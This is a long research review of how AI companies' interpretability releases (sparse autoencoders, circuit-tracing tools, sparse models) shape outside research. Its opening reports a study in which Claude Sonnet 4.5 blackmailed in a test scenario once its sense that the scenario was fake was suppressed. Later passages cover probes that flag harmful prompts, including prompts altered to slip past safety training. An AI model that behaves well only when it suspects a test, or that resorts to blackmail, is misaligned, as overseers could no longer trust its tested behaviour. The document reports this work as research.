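The team also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupts a task and asks it to reflect. The model then behaved more honestly on tasks that nobody interrupted. The training started from ten thousand prompts from Anthropic's production environments. An outside group could try the same training on an open model with its own tasks, but if it failed, the group would struggle to tell whether the idea or the substitute data was at fault.

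Outside researchers may need a model's weights to check a finding even when the method is public. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorts to blackmail in a scenario designed to tempt it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that it sometimes did when researchers suppressed its internal directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar concepts, which suggests that Claude had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda raised the more mundane possibility that suppressing those directions may also stop the model from writing that the scenario looks like a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expected some real effect, because Claude had avoided blackmail even when it hadn't written that. Someone with Claude's weights could test the two explanations separately.

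### Models up to 27 billion parameters and the frontier

Google DeepMind's dictionaries cover models up to the largest Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders cover models up to Llama 3.3 70B. The companies do not publish the sizes of their flagship models, so outsiders cannot calculate how much larger those are. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over six times as many as the largest Gemma 3. Even the number of layers in Claude is unclear. Gurnee and colleagues label layers of Sonnet 4.5 with numbers as high as 92, which could be a count or a percentage of the model's depth.

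Google DeepMind's example of behaviour that appears only in large models came from a 27-billion-parameter model that helped find a possible route to a cancer treatment. Gemma Scope 2 was not trained on that model, however. Other behaviour may appear only above 27 billion parameters. If a frontier model can plan a deception that Gemma cannot, the dictionaries for Gemma will contain no mechanism for it.

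Findings can also fail to carry over between models of similar size. In Gemma-4-E4B, van der Ben and colleagues found that the match with pleasantness peaked at layer 16 of 42 and was close to zero by layer 18 with one set of stories. In Apertus-8B, it was near zero for the first half of the model and then rose. A monitor that read emotions from a fixed depth could therefore work on one model and fail on the other.

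The workspace study has a similar case. In Claude's middle layers, swapping an intermediate concept such as France worked much better than swapping the answer, Paris. Gurnee's team needed this result to argue that Claude really reasons in two steps. Nanda found that the two swaps worked about equally well on some Qwen prompts, so a simpler explanation is possible for that model. He accepts that models have some kind of working memory but suspects that some of the more detailed claims about it will not generalise.

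Broad claims seem to hold across models better than details do. Three open models arrange emotions by pleasantness, and at least one uses concepts that never appear in its output. But researchers probably have to establish again for each model which layer to read, how strongly to intervene and whether a warning sign is reliable. Only the companies that make Claude, Gemini and GPT can do that for those models.

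### Reasons for withholding

Security is the strongest reason to keep weights closed. A company can't recall weights once people have copied them, and anyone who has them can train away the safeguards. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic announced stronger protection against theft of Claude Opus 4's weights when it released the model in May 2025. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

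Companies also keep the weights closed for commercial reasons, since customers pay for access to these models and competitors could sell the same thing if the weights were free. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for leaving out the model's size, hardware and training method. Interpretability may become a commercial advantage too, as Amodei warned it would at Anthropic.

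Neither reason explains why Anthropic didn't release the emotion stories. They are short fiction written by a model that anyone could pay to use, and Hollowell generated new ones. The code may have relied on internal tools that Anthropic didn't want to publish or rewrite, but this is a guess. The July release suggests the obstacle was effort or priority, because the workspace code also started out as a way to study Claude.

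### Reasons for releasing

The reasons the companies give for releasing tools all concern research and safety. Anthropic said in 2025 that it hoped its circuit-tracing library would help the wider community study how language models work internally. Google DeepMind later credited the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucinations, on information that a model has learned but does not disclose, and on training safer models. These studies have been done, so the benefit is real, though outsiders might have done some of them with other tools.

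The releases also appear to help competitors. Nanda wants to try the J-lens when auditing Gemini, and expects it to be moderately useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour. A company that cared only about its lead would have little reason to help a rival audit a model. The help was limited, though, because Nanda's team could have written the code from the paper.

Recruitment is a plausible motive, since someone who already knows a company's methods is presumably easier to hire and train. But no company has said that it releases tools for this purpose, and people can learn the methods from papers. The evidence for this motive, such as Anthropic's hiring of past Fellows, comes from the programmes around the releases, not the releases themselves.

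The desire for reputation is harder to separate from ordinary scientific pride. Google DeepMind called Gemma Scope 2 the largest release of its kind, and Anthropic published its workspace study with essays by well-known neuroscientists and philosophers. The essays included doubts, which companies usually leave out of their advertising. A company can also gain attention without releasing code. Hollowell describes the April study as the field's reference point on emotions in language models, though Anthropic had published none of the study's code.

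The fourth motive is to get more people using the company's own models. Google DeepMind comes closest to stating it when it says it hopes to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. This goal concerns researchers, and Gemma is free, so any profit would have to come indirectly, for example from developers who get used to Gemma and later pay for Google's cloud services. The motive explains the other two companies' releases poorly, because Anthropic built circuit-tracer for Google's and Meta's models, and OpenAI's sparse models can do little except complete simple Python code.

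### The argument about corporate influence

Critics of the industry would say that dependence on the companies matters more than their motives. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) reported that about 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They worried that companies would come to set the direction of basic research, and that public-interest work without commercial value would suffer.

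In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, argued that academics who need a company's data and computing power will tend to ask questions the company will tolerate. She compared this with the US military's influence on science during the Cold War. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023) extended the argument to free releases. When outsiders build on a company's open software, their improvements fit the company's systems and it can use them for free, but openness doesn't give the outsiders the computing power to build a rival.

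One argument for releasing tools is that they let people take part who otherwise couldn't. Hollowell's single-author study at the University of North Carolina supports this. It examined every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model using Google's weights, a community library and one data-centre GPU. No university could have afforded the study without an open model of that size.

The releases fit some of the critics' predictions. Anthropic said it looked forward to extensions that improve its circuit-tracing tools, and outsiders have supplied them. Hollowell used Anthropic's prompts, method and list of emotions, and deliberately changed only the model. A replication requires this, but it also means that a university researcher spent months on a question that a company had framed.

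The prediction that dependence will make academics uncritical has less support. Hollowell refused to count a correlation of 0.67 as a success, and the ETH team found that the arousal result depended on who wrote the stories. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues worked out which kinds of features the lens tends to detect and took no position on whether those features are related to a global workspace. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to models that run the same layers repeatedly, unlike the standard transformers in Anthropic's study.

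The emotion study also does not fit well with the idea that subsidies steer research. Anthropic had saved researchers almost no work, but they followed the study because its result was interesting and the company was prominent. Anthropic did not invent the question either. Hollowell traces it through years of earlier research, including a 2017 OpenAI model with a single neuron for sentiment.

The critics have a stronger case about the models themselves. Researchers can choose their own questions, but most of them still need weights that a company decided to publish. Apertus is an exception, because a group led by Swiss universities released its weights, training data and code. The version the ETH team used has eight billion parameters, and findings about it may not hold for Claude.

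## How far outside research follows the releases

Researchers who depend on published weights still decide which model to study, what to ask about it and which method to use. A release might influence each of these decisions, or it might only help researchers do what they already wanted to do more easily.

### Four ways a release could steer research

A release can make one method easier to use. Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, but released SAEs only have to be downloaded, so a researcher who would otherwise have fitted a probe may try an SAE. A release can also make one model the default subject, because an SAE for Gemma works only on Gemma. Both Gemma Scope papers list open questions, which could influence what other researchers study. Released SAEs can also become the benchmark that new methods have to beat.

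| Route | Evidence that the release steered research | Evidence that it followed demand |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Small groups switch from probes to SAEs after the release | Groups trained SAEs at their own expense before it, or still do for other models |
| Default model | Gemma is more common in SAE papers than in papers that use other methods | Gemma is about as common whatever the method |
| Questions | Outsiders take up a question after the company lists it, and leave it when the company does | Earlier papers had already raised the question, and outsiders continue after the company drops it |
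| Benchmark | New methods compete on the company's dictionaries and measures | Outsiders build their own tests |

Many papers could be counted either as following a release or as research that would have happened without it. A researcher who downloads an SAE to study fine-tuning saves money, but might have studied fine-tuning anyway with another tool.

Google DeepMind's explanations also support both readings. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that people were already excited about SAEs and that cost was holding back research outside industry. In 2025, Google DeepMind presented Gemma Scope 2 as a response to "a surge of recent work" with SAEs and praised the research that the first release had made possible. If both accounts are right, the first release responded to existing interest and then increased it, which helped to justify the second.

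### The two lists of open problems

Nanda's 2024 list has 25 questions under six headings, and the 2025 list has 22 under five. Eighteen questions appear in both, some reworded. The paper does not say who wrote the 2025 list.

| Subject | In both lists | Only in 2024 | Only in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding SAEs | Matching latents across layers; splitting of latents; what SAEs miss; how weights connect features in superposition | How latents relate to one another | None |
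| Practical uses | Fixing jailbreaks; finding new ones; steering with SAEs or with other vectors; using SAEs to improve other techniques | None | Hallucinations, unfaithful reasoning and emergent misalignment; spurious correlations; auditing games |
| Testing SAEs | Whether claims about latents are robust; non-linear features; latents that merge separate concepts | Whether SAEs find "true" concepts; an automatic measure of interpretability | Tasks on which SAEs compete with simple baselines |
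| Circuits | How Gemma adds numbers; methods for larger models; circuits that hold for every input | None | None |
| Older questions | Fine-tuning; chain of thought; learning from examples in the prompt; large-scale structure | Superposition across attention heads | None |
| Improving SAEs | None | Circular features; features spread over layers; lower numerical precision | None |
| Total | 18 | 7 | 4 |

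The biggest change is that the list no longer has a heading on improving SAEs. Google DeepMind says the list reflects how its views changed over the year, and that the company had become "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

The team had not answered most of the questions it dropped. Gemma Scope 2 made some progress on features that spread over several layers by including dictionaries designed to capture them. But the team also dropped its request for an automatic measure of interpretability, even though the same paper repeats that nobody agrees on how to measure an SAE's quality.

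Most of the new questions concern models behaving badly. Auditing games, in which researchers search a model for a planted flaw, resemble the experiment that Amodei described in April 2025. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's circuit-tracing work when it discusses unfaithful reasoning. At least some of the new questions seem to reflect what another company was already studying. The question about simple baselines is only partly new, since the heading for practical uses already included the phrase "compared to fair baselines" in 2024.

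Some of the shared questions also draw more on recent work in the 2025 version. Nanda had asked how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers. The new question is how Gemma 3 4B does it, and whether its method resembles the one Anthropic found in Claude. The fine-tuning question now also covers whether SAEs can detect the traces fine-tuning leaves, and it cites a 2025 paper by Julian Minder, Nanda and others.

Both lists built on earlier research. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues cited earlier work as starting points for 17 of their 25 questions. Researchers could also find questions in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a list for the whole field published that January. Three of its 29 authors gave Anthropic as their affiliation, though one of them had done the work before joining. Two others, Nanda and Conmy, gave Google DeepMind and had also worked on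 Gemma Scope. The rest came from universities, start-ups, and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and Apollo Research.

### Which questions outsiders took up

Nanda's 25 questions are so broad that almost any paper on SAEs will match one of them. A match is therefore weak evidence that the list influenced anyone.

Outside researchers have studied several of the questions that appear in both lists. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* used Gemma Scope 2 to test how robust claims about latents are. An independent researcher used the same release to study fine-tuning.

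Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, is also on both lists. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs that the researchers trained themselves for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. They used the default settings of a community library called sparsify and text from a public EleutherAI dataset. This was in January, four months before Alibaba released SAEs for its Qwen models. The researchers were therefore interested enough to train SAEs for models that had no company suite, and they could do so without much tuning.

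The questions that Google DeepMind dropped are a better test of whether its list determines what outsiders work on, and some outsiders kept working on them after December 2025. SynthSAEBench, the set of 16,000 artificial features, is for comparing SAE designs. By April 2026, according to Lin and colleagues, Chanin had used it to test five designs and planned to add new ones as they appeared. He had also let Claude try to improve SAEs on the benchmark without supervision. The benchmark addresses two questions missing from the 2025 list: how to design better SAEs and whether SAEs find "true" concepts.

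This is evidence that outsiders don't simply follow the list, but it covers a short period. Research projects take months, so work on some papers from the first half of 2026 probably began before the list changed.

### Counting the papers

There seems to be no published figure for the share of interpretability papers that use Gemma models or released SAEs. The usual substitutes, download counts and counts of models that cite a paper, are poor. Hugging Face does not track downloads of Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, one set of the 2024 SAEs, according to a notice on its download page. Hugging Face's page for the paper by Lieberum and colleagues lists eight models that cite it and no datasets. At least one of the eight is probably Google's own, because the download page cites the paper. Researchers who use an SAE in an experiment usually have no reason to upload a model, so this count misses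 most ordinary research.

Citations of the paper would be easier to count, but some come from papers that only mention Gemma Scope. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, cites it while explaining what SAEs are, but presents SAEs that Alibaba trained itself. Citation counts also miss anyone who uses the Gemma Scope SAEs through Neuronpedia and credits only the website.

Keyword searches for the field's papers have their own problems. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" mostly returned medical research on biological mechanisms, including a study of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Adding "neural networks" to the search excluded relevant papers that did not use the expected words. A reliable count would require reading the papers.

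Two published counts come fairly close, although neither measures the use of released SAEs:

- *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before. That implies about 27 in 2024. It attributes the growth to the spread of large language models into medicine, law and other fields where people need to understand their decisions. This is plausible, but the growth also followed the first Gemma Scope, and the count cannot separate the two causes.
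- *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews research on what language models know about syntax. Its authors sorted 140 mechanistic papers by method and found more than 80 methods. The two most common were probing and tests of behaviour, both of which predate SAEs. Free SAEs had clearly not taken over research on syntax, but the review includes papers written before any company released them.

Neuronpedia's April 2026 newsletter describes seven projects by people outside both Neuronpedia and the three companies. That is a very small sample, but anyone can repeat the count. The table sorts the projects by the most specific thing each one used from one of the companies or from Anthropic's Fellows.

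| What the project built on | Projects |
|---|---|
| Released weights or dictionaries | Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's catalogue of single weights; Wessel's tool for comparing latents |
| Circuit-tracer or its graphs | Transcoders from Meta; Kenney's search for recurring patterns |
| A published method or study | OpenMOSS's tracing of attention; Goldfine's replication of the emotion study |
| None of these | Zani's InterpKit |

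Six of the seven projects built on something from the companies or the Fellows, but only two used weights or dictionaries, the kinds of release that save the most computing. Wessel's tool is borderline because it can compare any latents on the site, and only its example comes from Gemma. Seven projects are far too few for a percentage. Neuronpedia works with all three companies and prefers to feature tools, so the sample probably overstates the companies' share.

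### The pull of a default

Teaching, as well as research, could make Gemma the usual subject of interpretability work. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that ARENA, a course for newcomers to interpretability research, will switch its material from the 2024 dictionaries to the new ones. Later students will therefore practise on Gemma 3, and may keep using it because they know it.

Defaults can also influence smaller choices. The quick-start code on Google's download page loads what Google calls canonical SAEs, which are the SAEs for each layer with closest to 100 latents active at a time. Google expected these to be "reasonably useful for most tasks". A researcher in a hurry may never try a sparser one, even though the number of active latents affects both accuracy and how many latents there are to interpret.

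But people do use models other than the default. Goldfine built his replication tool while learning through ARENA, and he tested it on Llama and Qwen models as well as Gemma.

Gemma 4 may allow a better test, because the SAEs that Neuronpedia lists for it come from Chanin instead of Google DeepMind. If researchers keep using Gemma 3 for work with SAEs but move to Gemma 4 for probes and other methods, Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 3 would be a likely reason, since the same company makes both models. Chanin's SAEs would weaken the contrast, but only for the Gemma 4 models he covers.

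### Fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B

The independent researcher Chopra (2026) studied fine-tuning in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra started from the observation that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot even though it barely changes the direction of the model's activations.

Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. One was trained on logical inference, one on school mathematics and one on refusing harmful requests, with 2,000 examples each. The fourth was trained to call software tools, with only 50 examples. Throughout training, Chopra ran the same test prompts through the original model and the fine-tuned copy and compared their activations. Chopra then ran those activations through Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for layers 7, 13 and 22, in three sizes.

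The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. These are the scores at the end of training, with the largest SAEs:

| Task | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
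| Calling tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in what the model represents. But an SAE can exaggerate small changes, because a tiny drop in a latent's score turns it off if the score was just above the threshold. Random changes to the activations might lower the similarity between latents just as much, and Chopra reports no test of this. The paper also gives the lowest score as 0.509 in the introduction but 0.557 in the table of results.

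To find out which concepts had changed, Chopra identified the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations. Chopra then pushed the original activations slightly in each direction and recorded which latents switched on or off. For each direction that caused unusually many switches, Chopra looked up the most affected latents on Neuronpedia, and GPT-5.4-mini sorted their labels into seven groups, including code, safety and reasoning.

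Chopra claims that safety training works differently from other fine-tuning because it mainly affects early layers. For refusals, Chopra counts 30 switched latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, compared with 10 and 20 for mathematics. But the method takes the top ten latents for each unusual direction, and every total is ten times the number of such directions. The refusal counts therefore reflect three unusual directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, which is much weaker evidence than 30 latents against 10 would be.

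Code-related latents also changed when the task had nothing to do with programming. For logical inference, they made up 40% of the switched latents in layer 22, though that was only four of ten.

Chopra's study is a good example of a release reducing the resources a method requires. One person without a laboratory could use nine finished SAEs and look up labels that someone else had paid for. The release also limited the study, as Chopra acknowledges, because the method works only where good SAEs exist. It's harder to credit the list of open problems with prompting the study. Chopra's introduction doesn't mention the list and instead cites the 2024 study by Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda on moving SAEs between base and chat models. Google DeepMind's researchers could have influenced the question through that study, even if Chopra never read their list.

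### Explaining single weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI started with simple tasks and looked for the circuits that perform them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used one of the same sparse models but started with a single weight and asked when it matters. Marin-Llobet is at Harvard. The paper gives no separate affiliation for Heimersheim, who was at Apollo Research in January 2025.

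Their procedure for one weight is automatic:

1. They set the weight to zero, run the model on a collection of text, and find the places where its predictions change most.
2. They give these places, with a few words of context, to a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash. It writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to describe when the weight matters. One might check whether the current token is a number between 200 and 210.
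3. They score each function and keep the best.
4. They test that function on text that the language model has not seen.

The score has two parts. The first is recovery, the share of the damage that disappears when the weight stays active only where the function says it matters:

recovery = 1 − (L(f) − L) / (L(0) − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L(0) is its loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L(f) is its loss with the weight active only in the places the function selects. The second part, the inverse, is the same calculation with the weight active everywhere else. A good description has high recovery and a low inverse, so the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

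Suppose the normal loss is 1.000 and removing a weight raises it to 1.010. Keeping the weight only where the function applies lowers the loss to 1.002, so recovery is 0.8. Keeping it only in the other places leaves the loss at 1.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.8, above the researchers' threshold of 0.75. A function that always returns "yes" would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so the researchers reject any function that applies to more than half of the text.

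Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared OpenAI's model with three others. Two came from a 2026 study by Drori, who trained a sparse model and a dense model of the same design on simple stories. The third was Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The table gives the percentage of each model's sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
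|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most trustworthy. Nearly all of Pythia's apparent successes fail the stricter test, while two-fifths of those from OpenAI's model pass. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because OpenAI's was trained only on Python, which may be easier to describe with short functions. Of Drori's models, the sparse one still has about six times as many reliably interpretable weights as the dense one.

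The percentages in the abstract differ between versions of the paper. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the column for new text. The July version gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

Even for OpenAI's model, about 85% of the sampled weights had no reliable short description. Weights with larger effects passed the strict test more often, and roughly a quarter did in the sparse models. The study covers only MLP weights, and knowing when a weight matters does not explain what it does in those cases.

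Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used OpenAI's released model to study a question that didn't come from the release. The model probably saved them a lot of computing, but they could have tried the method on Drori's models alone. Drori's work required training new sparse models, which shows that OpenAI's idea is being used even without its released weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their procedure to frontier models eventually, but someone would first have to find parts of a dense model that are as easy to interpret as a sparse model's weights.

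### Released dictionaries as a shared test

Researchers who want to make a claim about SAEs in general need SAEs from more than one group. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 44 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 release, plus six from Alibaba's suite.

Massive activations are rare values far larger than the rest, often at the first token of a text. They can make an SAE look better than it is. If a few of them account for most of the variance, an SAE can explain most of it by reproducing them, even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

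The researchers therefore calculated the unexplained share again for what they call content. It rose from 0.226 to 0.238 in one SAE for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B and from 0.186 to 0.197 in another. Both increases were small, probably because Google DeepMind had left out the special tokens at the start of each text. Alibaba's team had also filtered out very large activations but did not publish its cut-off, so outsiders could not apply exactly the same filter.

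The companies have some influence on how SAEs are benchmarked. A paper about SAEs is more convincing if it covers Gemma Scope, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI both used the same measure of unexplained variance. However, the researchers used the releases to show that this measure can mislead, and SynthSAEBench provides a test that does not depend on any company's model.

### Methods that began outside the companies

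If releases created the interest in these methods, outsiders should have started using them afterwards. The dates mostly point the other way.

Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey published a paper on SAEs for language models in September 2023, a month before *Towards Monosemanticity*. Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research, which is independent of the three companies. Cunningham later moved to the company side. By June 2024, an H. Cunningham was co-writing notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, and the name is also on the company's March 2025 study of Claude.

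In one case, an outside method influenced the design of a company's release. In 2024, Samuel Marks and five others developed sparse feature circuits, an early way to link SAE latents into a circuit. Two of them, Eric Michaud and David Bau, were at MIT and Northeastern University in January 2025. Lieberum and colleagues cite this work as a reason for covering every layer of Gemma 2, and describe their aim as "essentially scaling up" its approach to larger models.

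Dunefsky and Chlenski's paper on transcoders also came out before Gemma Scope, although Nanda was the third author. Google DeepMind trained some of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with a final stage that makes them preserve the model's predictions. That stage comes from a May 2024 paper by Dan Braun and three others, including Sharkey and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who were both at Apollo Research in January 2025.

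Goodfire's test of circuit tracing also used an older question, how GPT-2 compares years. Michael Hanna and two others had studied this in 2023, before Hanna became an Anthropic Fellow and helped write circuit-tracer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits Goodfire's test to Jack Merullo and six colleagues, including McGrath. The test's title includes the word "known" to describe the mechanism.

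These origins are strong evidence that interest came before the releases, but they don't show why the methods spread. A few well-equipped or unusually determined groups can invent a method that most researchers can't afford to use on a modern model, and free dictionaries could still explain why that method became common.

### Suites made by other groups

Several groups have made suites of their own for models that Google DeepMind does not cover:

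| Suite | Models | Dictionaries | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs at three sites in every layer, and transcoders | Public |
| Qwen-Scope, by Alibaba's Qwen team, May 2026 | Seven Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 models | SAEs for the residual stream in every layer | Private |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, June 2026 | Chat versions of Qwen 3 | SAEs at three sites in every layer | Public |

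*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces the last suite and criticizes Alibaba's on three points. Six of the seven models in Alibaba's suite are base versions, although people mostly use chat versions. The suite's training text is private, so nobody can repeat the training exactly. It also covers only one site per layer. The paper appeared a month after Alibaba's, so its researchers had probably begun before they knew what the company would release.

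Other groups have published smaller sets or single dictionaries. EleutherAI's SAEs are on Neuronpedia, Goodfire supplied an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, and Meta's researchers trained transcoders that work with circuit-tracer. This work suggests that Google DeepMind's releases are not the only reason outsiders use SAEs and transcoders.

Companies, including Alibaba and Meta, may still have considerable influence on the field. Alibaba's suite could attract researchers to Qwen, just as Gemma Scope could attract them to Gemma. It contains 544 SAEs, two for each of 272 layers.

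Alibaba's Qwen team presents SAEs mainly as tools for building better models, whereas Google DeepMind's 2025 list emphasises finding out why models misbehave. In one of the Qwen team's examples, a model answering an English question unexpectedly switches to Chinese. The team found that a latent for Chinese text was very active, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. It then used such latents during fine-tuning to make the switching less common. In another experiment, it strengthened latents for repetition to generate examples of endless repetition, a rare fault, and used them to train the model to avoid it. Researchers who follow Alibaba's examples may end up with a different agenda from those who follow Google DeepMind's list, even if they use the same method.

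The newer suites still draw on the older ones. The names Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope echo Gemma Scope, and all the suites in the table cover every layer. Alibaba's team took its method for preventing dead latents from OpenAI's 2024 paper and keeps a fixed number of latents active, as OpenAI did. The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs use Google DeepMind's JumpReLU design. Both companies had published their designs in papers, so other groups could have copied them even if neither company had released any dictionaries.

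## DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders and how the field responded

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving less priority to research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). That December it still released Gemma Scope's second, larger set of SAEs. Outside researchers could therefore keep using the team's free tools after it had stopped endorsing SAEs. They should have started to leave SAEs in 2025 if they had mainly been following the team's judgement, and carried on if they were following the tools or their own interests.

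### Detecting harmful requests

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs without a good way to tell whether they worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with what SAEs find. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on a practical task, reasoning that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already let researchers do something new.

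The task was to tell whether a user's prompt asked for something harmful. Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, then altered some of them, either to get a harmful request past a model's safety training or to turn a harmful-looking prompt into a harmless task. The correct label depended on what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused.

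A useful probe also has to work on out-of-distribution prompts, meaning prompts unlike its training data. The team took these from other datasets and altered some in ways the probes had not seen in training. The team had 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

The probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A dense linear probe could use all 3,584 numbers in an activation, while an SAE probe could use only 1 to 50 latents. The team expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe can pick up any accidental difference between harmful and harmless training prompts, but a probe with few latents should have to rely on the concepts that matter most.

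Instead, the dense probe generalized better than the probes built on sparse autoencoder latents. The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on out-of-distribution examples, which were unlike those in training. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents could fit it and handle new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on out-of-distribution prompts.

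The score to beat was 0.999, so an SAE probe could realistically only match it. Smith and colleagues also report that using five or more latents closed most of the gap, though a small one usually remained.

The SAEs might have failed because the team had trained them on ordinary documents instead of real chats. The team tested this by training some SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuning others on it. Both approaches worked about equally well, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

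Another experiment suggested that the SAEs were losing information. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions and compared it with one trained on the original activations. Its score was only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on out-of-distribution prompts, or 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned SAE. Reconstructions that work well on ordinary data can therefore still lack information a safety monitor needs.

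SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The corrections also helped the dense probe, so the final scores leave out some of what the SAEs contributed.

Smith and colleagues did not know why the SAE probes did worse. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may do so in a way the SAEs failed to capture. They guessed that there were several causes.

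The DeepMind team called its results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. Together with other groups' findings, though, the results led the team to speculate that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". The team had similar doubts about transcoders and crosscoders, but did not say that people should stop working on SAEs. It wanted researchers to spend less effort on small improvements in reconstruction and more on the method's basic limits, or on ways to train dictionaries with less compute.

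### Probing, steering and unlearning

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes more broadly. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball.

For each dataset, the researchers trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, picked the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. If SAEs were a useful addition, the test scores should have risen. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for only 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This can happen because the probe that does best on validation data may not do best on test data.

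SAEs did not help on average when the researchers reduced the training data or made one answer much rarer than the other, even though they did better in validation on up to 40 datasets. They also had no advantage when some training labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

One of those eight tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room", with test sentences in a different language from the training examples. Among the eight latents that best separated the training examples, one responded to living rooms and another to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the living-room latent raised the score on the test sentences by 0.024. Some of the failure therefore came from latents that had matched the training data by accident, the problem Smith and colleagues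 had hoped SAEs would avoid.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for steering, built from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. It uses 500 concepts sampled for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A method has to make the model write about a concept while still answering the user's question, and also recognise text that contains the concept.

A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the question, and how fluent it was. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which gives 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that is irrelevant to the question therefore scores 0.

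Asking the model to include a concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best ways to recognise a concept was to average the activations on texts that contain it and subtract the average on texts that don't. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

The comparison was not entirely even, because most of the other methods learned from labelled examples of each concept (144 in the main experiments), while the SAEs learned without labels. But the examples cost less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent for a full set, so a researcher who already knows which concept to look for saves very little by using a free SAE.

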